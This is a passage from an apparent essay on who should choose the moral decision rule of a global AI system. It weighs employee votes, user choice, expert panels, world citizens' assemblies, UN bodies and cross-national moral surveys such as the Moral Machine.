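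Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but they argue in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that eight sceptical arguments against it rest on misconceptions.

The main difficulty for a system that crosses borders is that administrators answer to one country's public. If A's regulator became highly open, A's citizens would gain much more influence over the company, but D's people would gain none. Himmelreich's remedy improves a government's relationship with its own people, so it doesn't address the boundary problem, which concerns everyone else.

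### Employees as the electorate

Even people who oppose public participation may not want managers to choose a moral rule alone. One proposal is to give the vote to the company's employees, who understand the product. They meet the test of subjection because they have to follow the company's instructions, and the test of solidarity because they usually share more of a common culture than strangers in four countries do. They also meet the test of affected interests. Most outsiders meet only this last test, which supporters of the proposal think entitles them to comment or test the product, but not to an equal vote.

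González-Ricoy and Magaña give the best reason for treating employees differently from outsiders. A company can restrict what outsiders do, for instance by polluting a river where they swim. It has more control over employees, because it sets their goals during the working day and can change them at short notice. Firms exist largely because this is cheaper than renegotiating a contract every time the market changes. A law can limit pollution without destroying the firm, but it can't specify in advance every instruction a manager may give. Employees therefore need a vote to protect themselves, while regulation can often protect everyone else.

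They judge each possible electorate by whether it restrains objectionable power and keeps production efficient. Employees do well on both counts. A review they cite found that putting workers on company boards had either no effect or a slightly positive effect on productivity and profits. They expect that giving outsiders final authority would slow decisions and leave managers with too many goals at once. The all-affected principle would also give votes to rival companies, because a firm's prices affect their interests.

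Stehr (2022), in *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks the all-affected principle suits companies better than a principle that covers only people who must obey them, because the power people most fear in large companies often involves no contract. Apple had no authority over the Irish government, but it secured an enormous tax break. German carmakers had no authority over the German government, but their lobbying blocked stricter emission rules at EU level. A principle based on obedience misses both cases. Under the all-affected principle, the largest companies would need to answer to people all over the world.

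He accepts that this has a serious drawback. Competitors who can vote on one another's plans are no longer really competing, and he says that applying the principle consistently gives us a reason to replace the market with democratic planning. He treats the worldwide electorate as an ideal that practical arrangements can only approximate. That electorate could leave the shift schedule of a Hungarian factory to the people who work there, and regulation could protect outsiders where a vote was impractical.

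Employees' claim to a vote is harder to justify for an AI system's moral rule than for a shift schedule. The claim comes from the power that managers have over them at work, which could justify a say over their hours, their pay and perhaps what they help to build. That power does not explain why a few thousand employees should have the final say over how a system treats 65 million users, especially if their pay depends on sales.

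González-Ricoy and Magaña can reply that the state should regulate whatever the employees get wrong. That works if the company and the people it harms are under the same government. But D's people are not under A's government, and A's parliament can ignore them without consequence. González-Ricoy and Magaña also consider a version of the all-affected principle that counts only people whom a company affects in an objectionable way, and D's fishers might qualify. But moral theories can disagree about whether a harm is objectionable.

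The employee view has its own boundary problem. In *Migration and demos in the democratic firm*, Cockburn and Preminger use a case study of a worker-owned firm to argue that workplace democracy raises new political questions about the firm's demos and about workers who move across its boundaries.

The answers to these questions could decide the vote at an AI developer. Suppose the company employs 4,000 people in A and pays another 6,000 in C by the task to rate the system's answers. If both groups vote like other adults in their countries, the employees choose X by 2,400 votes to 1,600. With the raters included, X gets 4,200 votes out of 10,000 and loses. González-Ricoy and Magaña would probably include the raters if they worked under the company's rules and depended on it as employees do, whatever their contracts called them. They note that about a third of self-employed people in the EU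 are in that position. The company could also change its electorate on its own by hiring the raters through an agency or replacing them with software.

### Choice among different systems

Customers can influence a company without belonging to any electorate. If several developers sell systems that follow different moral rules, each person can pick the one she prefers, and nobody has to win a majority. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley criticises what he calls "homogenizing democracy", which tries to discover the majority's values and arrange all of society around them. He points out that a liberal society stops Christians from making others go to church. On this view, a vegetarian and a butcher can each have an assistant that suits them.

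The case for user choice is strong where a choice mostly concerns the person who makes it. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* objects that access to technology realises democratic ideals only in part, because democracy centres on a fair and equal procedure for deciding matters of public concern. A defender of user choice can answer that what a person eats for dinner is not a matter of public concern, but that answer doesn't cover the effects that one person's assistant has on somebody else.

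People in D have no system to choose. If all 65 million users pick the rule they prefer, 36 million will have systems that follow X, and the owners of the fishing fleets near D may be among them. A vote of all four countries would have chosen Y. Wider choice among systems does not help D and may do harm. Suppose 99 fleets pick a system that will not fish a breeding ground and one fleet picks a system that will. The fish may disappear even though 99% of the buyers chose as D's people wanted.

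People also often use systems that someone else chose. Employers buy the software that screens job applicants, and usually the software their staff use. A hospital's patients and nurses may have had no say in which system it uses. Competition makes developers attentive to buyers, whose interests may conflict with those of the people who use the system or are affected by it.

### Markets with few suppliers

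Choice also depends on how many developers there are. Suppose all 65 million users need a system and each developer offers only one rule. Users choose a system with the rule they prefer if one is available, and divide evenly among systems that suit them equally well.

| Number of developers | If the last developer offers X like the others | If it offers Y instead | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
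| Two | 32.5 million users | 29 million users | X |
| Three | 21.7 million users | 29 million users | Y |

With two developers, both do best by offering X, and the 29 million people who prefer Y have to use a system that follows a rule they dislike. With three, one of them does better by serving that group. In this simple market, a minority gets what it wants only if its share of the users is larger than one developer's equal share of the market, so a group of 10% would need more than ten developers.

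Real markets are less rigid. One developer could sell two versions, or charge a minority more for a system of its own. But the developer would decide which rules to offer, and it would have little reason to offer a version that appealed mainly to poor customers. A government could require developers to offer a choice, which is close to the safeguard that Steingrüber and Baum recommend against systems that are too similar. Officials would then have to decide which moral differences were important enough to require a separate version, so the market would no longer be an alternative to making that decision politically.

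People may still have a claim to a vote even when they have real options for leaving. González-Ricoy and Magaña imagine a rich EU citizen who can move between member states at no cost. Her country takes away her vote because she can always leave, and she complains. Most of us would think she had good reason to complain.

A supporter of user choice can say that the cases differ because a country gives its residents orders for as long as they stay, while an assistant that will not buy meat gives its owner none. This answer is convincing for a chatbot with good alternatives, but less so for a system that people need in order to see a doctor or open a bank account.

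Bengtson would keep votes but sees the ability to leave as a reason to adjust their weight. A doctor can usually emigrate more easily than someone without qualifications, so a country's decisions are less of a threat to her control over her life. He argues that people who value equal relations therefore have a reason to give the less mobile person's vote more weight, though other reasons may favour equal votes. Applied to AI, this would give more weight to the votes of people in places where one system has no rivals. Someone would also have to measure how easily each person could leave.

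### Leaving the rule to experts

If neither a vote nor a market can settle the matter, a developer might consult experts. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that experts could justify a system's constraints with a rule designed for moral uncertainty, such as maximising expected choiceworthiness.

The case for leaving the choice between X and Y to experts is better than it may sound, because the choice involves technical problems that few voters will have met. For example, the favourite-theory rule can give a different result when somebody divides one theory into ten. We let engineers decide how thick an aircraft's wing should be, and we would not want the passengers to vote on it.

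We can test a wing, but moral philosophers have no comparable way to show that a decision rule works. Experts therefore have to rely on arguments, and the arguments for a rule can't come from the rule itself. Steingrüber and Baum write that the strength of a justification that a decision rule provides depends on the theoretical case for that rule.

Using the rules to choose between them may not help. In the opening farm example, X rejects the crueller method because its weighted total is 1.1 points below that of changing nothing. Y accepts the method because Y's favourite theory puts it 1 point ahead. Suppose the experts have a credence of 0.48 in X and 0.52 in Y, and treat these points as comparable.

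- If they follow the rule they think more likely to be right, they follow Y and adopt the crueller method.
- If they weight the points by their credences, the crueller method gets (0.48 × −1.1) + (0.52 × 1) = −0.008, so they reject it.

The experts now face the original disagreement at a higher level. The two approaches would agree under other credences, but the experts won't necessarily have those credences.

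They can avoid the circle, as philosophers do, by giving independent reasons for X, for example that it treats moral doubt in the same way as ordinary risk. But those reasons then have to justify the constraint, and people who doubt that anyone can compare scores across moral theories do not accept them. The experts then have a good argument but cannot show everyone that it is correct, which is the same position the developer was in before it consulted them.

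A developer still has to choose something, and the best available argument is a better basis than chance. But having the best argument may not entitle anyone to impose the result. A financial adviser with excellent reasons for moving a client's savings still needs the client's permission. Steingrüber and Baum mention that democrats could reject justification by the best available argument as the wrong kind altogether.

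Somebody also has to appoint the experts, and that person could predict the panel's answer fairly well, as an organiser who drew up the list of voters could in the four-country example. Decision theorists might well favour X, whereas Kantians who think moral theories can't be scored might reject the whole exercise.

### The matching objection to democrats

Steingrüber and Baum raise a similar difficulty for democrats, which they call the bootstrapping problem. Democrats who propose a vote assume that each person should count equally, and those who propose a discussion assume that it should include everyone and coerce no one. But some of the people the AI system affects may reasonably reject these assumptions.

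In the farm example, someone who believes that animals matter as much as people will not regard an all-human electorate as neutral, since she thinks it leaves out those with the most to lose. Another person may believe that religious teaching settles the question and that no majority could change the answer. Telling either of them that the vote was equal repeats the assumption they reject.

The objection to rule by experts is slightly more damaging than the objection to majority rule. Experts ask the losing side to accept that other people's judgement is better than theirs. A majority asks the losers to accept only that nobody's vote counted for more than theirs, so they can go on thinking that the winners are wrong. Many people with deep moral disagreements accept this within their own countries. But a democrat can't tell the people of D that their votes counted equally if they had no vote,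 so this advantage of majority rule depends on an answer to the boundary problem.

The public and experts could share the work. Steingrüber and Baum divide the choice of a system's constraints into three tasks: identifying the relevant reasons, measuring their strength, and combining them into a verdict. Members of the public might say which reasons matter to them, while experts add any the public has overlooked. This would be a sensible way to learn how a system affects fishing families or job applicants. But X and Y differ over how to combine the reasons, experts also disagree about this, and dividing the work does not settle who should choose between X and Y.

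## Proposals for a global decision-making body

If no country, company or group of users has a clear right to choose the moral rule of a worldwide AI system, humanity as a whole could choose it. Goodin's version of the all-affected principle comes close to requiring this. Sceptics such as Song reply that humanity is not a demos, because people across the world lack the solidarity that democracy needs.

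### Whether humanity can be a demos

In *Can there be a global demos?*, List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) separate the compositional question of who should belong to a proposed demos from the performative question of whether those people could make decisions together and carry them out. A group defined by a principle of membership may be too divided to decide anything.

List and Koenig-Archibugi define a demos as a group of people, picked out by a suitable test of membership, whom democratic institutions could turn into a state-like agent. An agent, in their sense, is anything that has beliefs and preferences and acts on them, such as a cat. The institutions don't have to exist yet, but there must be a feasible way to create them from present circumstances. The people of a stable democracy easily meet this definition. The people of Yugoslavia did not meet it while their country was breaking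 up, and List and Koenig-Archibugi think Iraqis were too divided to meet it just after the invasion of 2003.

In practice, the group needs consistent collective preferences, which they call external coherence, but majorities don't always have them. In their example, a third of the world wants all countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions, a third wants only rich countries to do so, and a third wants no cuts. Depending on people's second choices, each option can lose a majority vote to one of the others.

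This can't happen in a vote between maximising expected choiceworthiness (rule X) and following the favourite theory (rule Y), because one of the two must win unless they tie. But someone might propose rule Z, under which the system refuses to act if any moral theory with a credence above 1% strongly objects. Suppose the world divides into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
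|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

If two-thirds of an electorate prefer rule X to rule Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X, it makes no sense to ask which rule the electorate wants.

The group also needs enough internal cohesion that its members see the issue in broadly the same terms, even if they disagree about the answer. One sign of this is that the options can be arranged on a line and each person likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved that majority preferences can't form a cycle in this case, and that the median member's favourite wins or ties against every alternative.

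The three rules have a natural order of Y, X, Z. Y ignores every theory except the favourite, X counts each theory in proportion to its credence, and Z lets an unlikely theory block an action. The preferences of Groups 1 and 3 fit this order, but Group 2 ranks X last, for which there is a good philosophical reason. People who think that nobody can compare scores across moral theories will regard X's arithmetic as meaningless, and may prefer either of the other rules. The technical dispute about comparing theories could therefore stop a world electorate from reaching a stable decision, even if every voter was well informed.

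List and Koenig-Archibugi suggest measuring cohesion by the largest share of people whose preferences fit a single line, which here is two-thirds. If group 2 grew to 52% and the others shrank to 24% each, Y would beat both alternatives and the electorate would have a consistent preference. But the measure would rise only to 76%, and people would understand one another no better. List and Koenig-Archibugi regard such measures as rough diagnostic tests. They also report that studies of real opinion have found few circular majorities, although none of the studies that they know of covered opinion across borders.

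### What the criminal court negotiations showed

Their evidence that a divided world can become more coherent is the talks that created the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In the mid-1990s, governments were divided into three groups.

- **Like-minded states** wanted a strong, independent court. Failing that, they preferred one under the UN Security Council to a weak one.
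- **Conservative states** wanted a weak court or none, because they feared that great powers would use it against them. Their second choice was a strong court that the Security Council did not control.
- **Restrictive states** wanted Security Council control, and would have taken a weak court over a strong one.

These preferences form a cycle like the one in the table above, so an early vote might have defeated every option. In July 1998, however, 120 governments voted for a strong court, 7 voted against and 21 abstained. List and Koenig-Archibugi give much of the credit to years of discussion in UN committees, regional conferences and workshops with campaigners, whose coalition grew to more than 800 organisations. The chair of the final conference also helped by putting together a package with some concessions. Most of the new support came from states that had previously taken no clear position.

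The case is better evidence about governments than about humanity. List and Koenig-Archibugi treat governments as stand-ins for their peoples, though they admit this is questionable. Governments that disliked the result could also stay out. The United States, China, India and Russia, with about two-fifths of the world's people, are not members of the court. The negotiators started from a widely shared horror of genocide, whereas most people have never considered how a machine should act when moral theories disagree.

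List and Koenig-Archibugi conclude only that a global demos "no longer seems completely unattainable" on some issues, but that is enough to answer the charge that the idea is incoherent. Valentini, in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, similarly finds that none of four readings of the sceptics' slogan conclusively rules out global democracy. Even if a global demos is possible, an AI developer would still need an actual institution to consult.

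### A world assembly chosen by lot

Sortition, which means choosing the members of a body by lot, would avoid a vote of billions of people. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, proposed a world assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), soon after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both companies and national governments.

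The race to build advanced AI has been compared to a stag hunt, in which all the hunters must stay at their posts to catch a stag, but any of them can leave and be sure of a hare. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 1. A hunter who stays while someone else leaves gets nothing, so staying is the better choice only if the chance that all the others will stay is above one in four. If a hunter has five companions, each with an 80% chance of staying, the chance that they all stay is 33%. With seven companions it is 21%, so the hunter goes after a hare even though everyone would rather have the stag.

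On this account, governments and companies could slow down without a world power forcing them to, if they trusted one another. Landemore and Tang want independent inspection and a witness all sides find credible. Inspectors who are hired by the companies and use the companies' own risk thresholds would not reassure a rival government.

Landemore had published a separate plan for choosing values a month earlier. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a "global constitution for AI" and would produce it in three stages:

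1. AI companies use their own models to ask people around the world what they want from the technology, what it should never do and who should govern it. The models draft an interim text within months.
2. People discuss and revise the text with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, send their results to a final global assembly. It can ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. The UN would be the natural body to convene it.

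The first stage would be fast because the companies already reach so many people. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Landemore gives figures of more than 900 million for Google's Gemini and a billion for Meta AI. Even if nobody used more than one, that would be about 2.9 billion people, or 35% of humanity. Landemore accepts that a text based on an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. She answers that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of declaring them void. But generations of women had to live under those constitutions before anyone corrected them.

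The Citizens' Track on AI would start from local meetings instead. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) describes a plan to connect community assemblies around the world to international meetings through "docking points", where officials would have to make room for the assemblies' results. Its aims include bringing AI models and government policies closer to what different publics want. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) reports that the founding white paper came out on 6 July 2026, to coincide with the opening of a UN meeting on AI. The Citizens' Track on AI lists the Global Citizens' Assembly among its supporters. In September 2026 the project was still running workshops to design a toolkit for local organisers.

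### What past assemblies did

Global assemblies have met before, mostly about the climate. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) cites an online pilot assembly in 2021. The organisers drew places at random from a map of the world's population and recruited 100 members near those places. The members agreed on a declaration and presented it at that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow, but no government had promised to follow it.

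A citizens' track on climate governance began at the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil, according to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026). Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) reports that a global assembly on climate and food security had completed its international sessions by March 2026. Companies have also held such discussions. In 2022, Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality, the largest example Landemore cites in which participants deliberated with one another.

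These cases are good evidence that people who share neither a language nor a government can discuss a difficult subject together, but much weaker evidence that anyone with power will act on what they conclude.

### How many seats a small country gets

A fair lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat, which leaves most small countries with none. A 1,000-seat assembly for a world of 8.2 billion people has one seat for every 8.2 million. A country of 1.3 million, about the size of Mauritius, would average 0.16 seats and have no member in about 85% of assemblies. India would average about 177 seats and China about 173.

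The organisers could reserve one seat for each of the 193 UN member states and distribute the other 807 by population. Mauritius would then expect 1.13 seats, seven times its proportional share, and India would drop to about 144 seats. This would bring in someone who knows what life is like in Mauritius, but people there would have a far better chance of a seat than people in India.

A larger assembly would also reproduce the wishes of the public more reliably. In the four-country example, 60.3% of all adults prefer Y. If members voted as they would have before any discussion, a random assembly of 1,000 would almost certainly choose Y too, while an assembly of 100 would fail to choose Y about 2% of the time. Only 50.5% of adults in A, B and C combined prefer Y, so an assembly of 1,000 drawn from those three countries would choose X more than a third of the time.

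Supporters of sortition can argue that members have time to learn about the subject and change their minds, so the assembly is not meant to reproduce a snap vote. That time could be very useful for a question as unfamiliar as this one. But the rest of the public has not been through the same discussion. If the assembly chooses X after a week of study and most of the public still prefers Y, the assembly can no longer claim to share the public's preference, so its authority has to come from the quality of its discussion.

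### Decision by states through the UN

The UN already gives governments a worldwide forum. On 26 August 2025, its General Assembly set up two bodies for AI without a vote (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). Both grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on international cooperation that all 193 member states adopted in 2024 (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). A UN draft from July 2025 limited their work to non-military uses of AI.

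The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence and has 40 members, balanced by gender and region. According to Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count*, they serve in a personal capacity for three years, must disclose conflicts of interest, and elect co-chairs from both developed and developing countries. By July 2026 the panel had warned that AI can erode people's shared sense of reality and questioned whether existing liability law can hold multinational companies to account.

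The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss cooperation. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will next meet in New York in 2027. Its sessions covered the opportunities and effects of AI, unequal access, safety, and human rights. The first of these themes included ethics, so a later meeting could discuss how AI systems should act when moral theories disagree.

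Two co-chairs run the Dialogue, and their summary of the discussion is its main product. They invited written submissions and held consultations beforehand, according to *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026). The UN Secretary-General also has some influence over the agenda. António Guterres convened an earlier advisory body on AI in 2023, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the choice of his successor critical.

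In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of campaign groups welcomed the first meeting but found that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that other participants had few chances to engage directly with governments. They also asked the UN to help people from poorer countries get visas so that they could enter the United States and speak in New York.

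Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can bind a state or a company. The panel supplies evidence, and the Dialogue ends in a summary. The campaign groups want future meetings to lay the basis for binding standards, which would require governments to negotiate a treaty or pass their own laws. The UN Security Council can issue binding orders, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief it on AI in September 2026. But the Council deals with threats to peace, which are unlikely to include an AI system's choice of farming methods, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

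### One state, one vote

If governments voted on a moral rule, states with a very small share of the world's population could decide the result. Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so 97 of the 193 members form a majority. By recent estimates, the 97 least populous members have about 280 million people in total, or 3.4% of the world's 8.2 billion.

| Group of UN members | Votes | Approximate population | Share of world population |
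|---|---|---|---|
| 97 smallest (a simple majority) | 97 | 280 million | 3.4% |
| 129 smallest (a two-thirds majority) | 129 | 710 million | 8.7% |
| 7 largest | 7 | 4.2 billion | 51% |

The 97 smallest states include Norway, Singapore, Israel, Libya and Tuvalu, so they are unlikely to vote together. The figures therefore describe what the voting rule permits rather than what usually happens. Defenders of equal votes can also argue that states agreed to join the UN as equals, and that a small country has few other ways to resist a large one. This is a reason to protect Tuvalu from decisions that others make about it, but it less clearly justifies giving Tuvalu's government as much say as India's over a system that people in both countries use.

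One compromise is a double majority, which the EU's governments use for many decisions. A proposal would need the support of at least 97 states that together contain more than half of the world's people. This would prevent very small states from imposing a rule on everyone else, but the seven largest states together could block any rule. In the four-country example, Y passes both tests because three of the four countries, with 200 million of the 300 million adults, prefer it.

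### A formal role for companies

A world body could also let AI companies take part in its decisions. They understand the systems, and a rule they helped make would probably be easier to put into practice. Erman and Furendal ask when this would be democratic in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, and distinguish two roles a company might have.

A "democratic agent" makes decisions on behalf of other people and needs their authorisation. Voters can authorise an agent directly, as when they elect the European Parliament. A body that is already authorised can also pass on its authority, as when elected governments appoint members of the European Commission. Nobody has authorised AI companies in either way. A company that faithfully reported what its users wanted would still not be entitled to decide for them, just as an accurate pollster is not entitled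 to sit in parliament.

An "agent of democracy" only strengthens democratic values, for instance by publishing information or helping more people take part. Erman and Furendal think companies could do this, as long as their commitment is more than a way to win customers' trust. Their doing so would improve the conditions for democracy without giving them any right to decide.

Erman and Furendal distinguish three sources of influence. Companies have epistemic authority, because people trust their knowledge, and market authority, because of their economic power. Campaign groups and charities can have moral authority. States have sometimes delegated power to organisations with moral authority. The Geneva Conventions, for example, give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor compliance with humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal expect that organisations with moral authority,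 and possibly some with epistemic authority, could gain a similar role in AI governance. They think companies whose influence comes from the market have little prospect of gaining one.

The theory does not fully explain that last judgement. If delegation by elected governments is enough to make someone a democratic agent, governments could delegate to a company as well as to the Red Cross. They have already done something similar in the International Labour Organization, the UN agency that sets labour standards. Each member state sends four delegates, two representing the government, one representing employers and one representing workers, and each delegate votes independently.

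A better reason to keep companies away from the vote is that they have a stake in the result. The International Labour Organization deals with this by giving workers as many votes as employers. If the four countries copied it, each would have two votes for its government, one for AI companies and one for people the systems affect. If the companies always vote for X and everyone else follows the majority in their own country, Y wins by 9 votes to 7. If companies also controlled the votes meant for affected people, X would win by 10 to 6. Companies could therefore have a formal role without controlling the outcome, but much would depend on who chose the delegates for affected people.

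The public could also take part in a company's decisions. Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy, published a proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to add a citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board or to replace the appointed members with one. Such an assembly could have real power over OpenAI's systems, but none over those of its competitors.

### What each body would be for

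| Design | Who counts | Who sets the agenda | What it may decide | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore and Tang's assembly | A cross-section of humanity | Its proposers, who have fixed the topic | The pace of advanced AI | It relies on trust instead of force |
| Landemore's AI constitution | Users of AI at first, then members of assemblies | Companies at first, with the UN convening the last stage | What AI is for and what it must never do | Nobody by law |
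| Citizens' Track on AI | People in local and global assemblies | Local organisers and the hosts of international meetings | Advice on AI models and policy | Nobody |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, with others consulted | Two co-chairs | Nothing binding; it discusses cooperation | Nobody |
| Scientific panel | 40 experts | The panel, within its UN mandate | What the evidence shows | Nobody |
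| Voting body with company seats | Governments, companies and affected people | Whoever the founding treaty names | Whatever the treaty allows | States that accept its rules |

Landemore's constitution is the only proposal that is mainly a plan for choosing values. The Citizens' Track also covers values, since it aims partly to influence how AI models behave. Landemore and Tang's assembly is about pace and safety. The UN bodies discuss ethics and rights but have no mandate to choose an AI system's principles. None of these proposals mentions a vote between moral aggregation rules.

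An assembly might still be better suited to that task than to technical regulation. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* (2026) recommends assemblies for stating values and acceptable risks, setting limits on what officials can later do, and reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately. Deciding how much weight a machine should give to an unlikely moral theory partly means deciding how much moral risk is acceptable. Members could consider this through cases such as the farm example, without learning the theory behind each rule.

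### Decisions without enforcement

A world assembly could spend months choosing a policy, and the company could still keep its existing one. Landemore compares her constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She would add practical penalties for those who refuse, such as exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable arrangements for buying chips.

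The history of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is encouraging about the long run. The UN adopted it in 1948, and states later turned much of it into two binding treaties, but these came into force only in 1976. A developer has to choose a rule long before similar pressure could build. Practical penalties could work faster, but they would depend on the few states and companies that control AI research and chips. If the developer's home state were among the countries that refused, the others might have little to threaten it with.

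Landemore and Tang's argument that trust can replace force also applies better to the pace of AI development than to values. If all sides would gain from slowing down together, they are in a stag hunt, and mainly need to know that the others will slow down too. But a company that disagrees with the assembly about values wants a different rule, and knowing that others will comply would not change that. Better inspection could show that it had ignored the assembly, but would not give the company a reason to comply.

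The most realistic reply is that the home state could enforce the assembly's choice, just as it could enforce rules that other countries' legislatures chose. A company could also promise in its contracts to follow the assembly. Either way, the assembly's choice would apply only as long as that government or company kept its promise.

### Control of the question

Whoever organises a global decision can influence it before anyone votes. When majority preferences form a cycle, as in the table of X, Y and Z, the order of the votes determines the winner. If the assembly first votes between X and Y, X wins and then loses to Z. If it starts with Y and Z, Y wins and then loses to X. If it starts with Z and X, Z wins and then loses to Y. A chair who knew the members' preferences could obtain any of the three results by following an ordinary procedure.

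Landemore's first stage gives companies even more influence, because their models would both ask the questions and summarise the answers. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading AI models with surveys from 88 countries. The models often held more extreme values than the average person surveyed, and some were more secular or individualist than any society. Such models could write a draft that leans towards their own values without anyone intending it.

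Her remedy is to use several models, so that their disagreements are recorded, and to let people correct the draft in the later stages. She would also publish regional differences instead of blending all the answers into one. These precautions are sensible, but models from a few similar companies may share a bias, and people tend to edit a draft more readily than they start again. Letting members add options to the ballot and decide the order of votes would help more. The Citizens' Track could also help, since local assemblies could raise questions that neither a company nor a UN co-chair had thought of.

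### Members from undemocratic states

In a vote of governments, a ruler who has never won a fair election has the same say as a fairly elected prime minister. On Erman and Furendal's account, this is wrong because only an elected government can pass its voters' authorisation on to an international body.

Excluding such governments would also exclude their people, who may be affected as much as anyone. Excluding China alone would leave out about 17% of the world's population. Admitting these governments keeps them in the discussion and may make them more willing to accept the result, but these practical benefits do not make a government's vote a decision by its people.

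Sortition offers a better answer, because the organisers invite citizens directly instead of going through their governments. A woman who has never been able to vote in a free election at home could have the same say in a world assembly as a member from Norway. In practice, her government might stop the organisers from recruiting, choose the candidates itself, or punish her for what she says. Secret ballots and anonymous online sessions would give her some protection. If the organisers couldn't protect her, they would have to decide whether to leave her country's seats empty or fill them with exiles, who may want different things from the people still living there.

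### Permanent minorities

Some groups would repeatedly lose worldwide majority votes. The UN estimates that there are about 476 million Indigenous people, who could expect 58 seats in an assembly of 1,000. They would be much better represented than at the Global Dialogue, but would still have far too few seats to win a vote when their interests differed from everyone else's. A small country with one reserved seat would be in an even weaker position.

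Defenders of global democracy can point out that minorities within states face the same problem, and that constitutions protect them with rights that a majority can't easily remove. A world assembly could leave some matters off its agenda, or require broad support across regions before adopting a rule. People also belong to different minorities on different questions. Someone in Mauritius may agree with most Indians about animals and with most Norwegians about privacy, so she need not be outvoted every time.

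That reply is weaker for a single vote on one moral rule, as Miller's point about repeated votes implies. In the four-country example, 119 million people would have to live with Y, and 60 million of them are in A, where X has a clear majority. Letting A keep X would satisfy most people there, but the world assembly would no longer be choosing one rule for everyone, and what the system did for users in A could still harm people in D.

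## Whether publics in different countries would choose different rules

In the four-country example, the choice of electorate matters because the countries disagree. If every public preferred the same rule, any electorate would choose it, and a developer could consult whichever people were easiest to reach. The people it left out could still complain that nobody had asked them, but they would live under the rule they wanted.

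### The Moral Machine

The best-known evidence comes from the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016. Visitors saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose between two outcomes. In one scenario, the car could hit three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy. The scenarios varied nine factors, including how many people were at risk, how old they were and whether they were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

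Worldwide, users most strongly preferred saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was equivalent to saving them in about three of every four choices between young and old. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 users by how similar their average preferences were. This produced a Western cluster of North America and much of Europe, an Eastern one that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one made up largely of Latin America.

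The clusters differed mainly in how strong their preferences were. Users in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for saving the young, and those in the Southern cluster had a stronger one. These differences are unlikely to be noise, because users tended to choose more like Americans in countries where people also answered the World Values Survey more like Americans (a correlation of 0.49).

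The project's public website can make the differences look larger than they are, because it rescales each preference so that the country where it is weakest scores 0 and the country where it is strongest scores 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the scores for saving more people as 0.68 for the United States, 0.53 for Mexico, 0.21 for China and 0.00 for Japan. Japan scored 0 because its users had the weakest preference of 117 countries, but they may still have preferred to save more people.

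Anyone could use the site, and national samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their users chose to take part and may not represent their countries. Inside Science pointed out that the volunteers could all afford internet access, and quoted the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who wondered "who are the right people to make these kinds of decisions".

Another problem is that the experiment offered only two buttons, so a user who thought a car should ignore people's ages still had to save either the young or the old. Fleischfresser's *How morally egalitarian are we?* reports that other researchers challenged the results and suggested that people may be more egalitarian than the experiment implied. A German ethics commission had already said in 2017 that cars should not distinguish between people by age. A button for equal treatment might have removed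 some of the differences between countries or produced new ones.

The same website offered three versions of an older puzzle, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone sacrifices one person. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 people. On average across countries, 81% would divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one worker. 72% would divert it if that worker's body were needed to stop it, and 51% would push a man off a footbridge into its path. The three sacrifices had the same order of acceptance in all 42 countries, but the share of people who accepted each one varied, especially on the footbridge. The sample was again skewed, with young, college-educated men making up about a third of it.

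Publics that rank options in the same order can still vote differently. Average support for diverting the trolley is 81%, so two countries that differed moderately would both still have majorities in favor. Support for pushing the man averages 51%, so even a small difference between two countries could produce opposite majorities.

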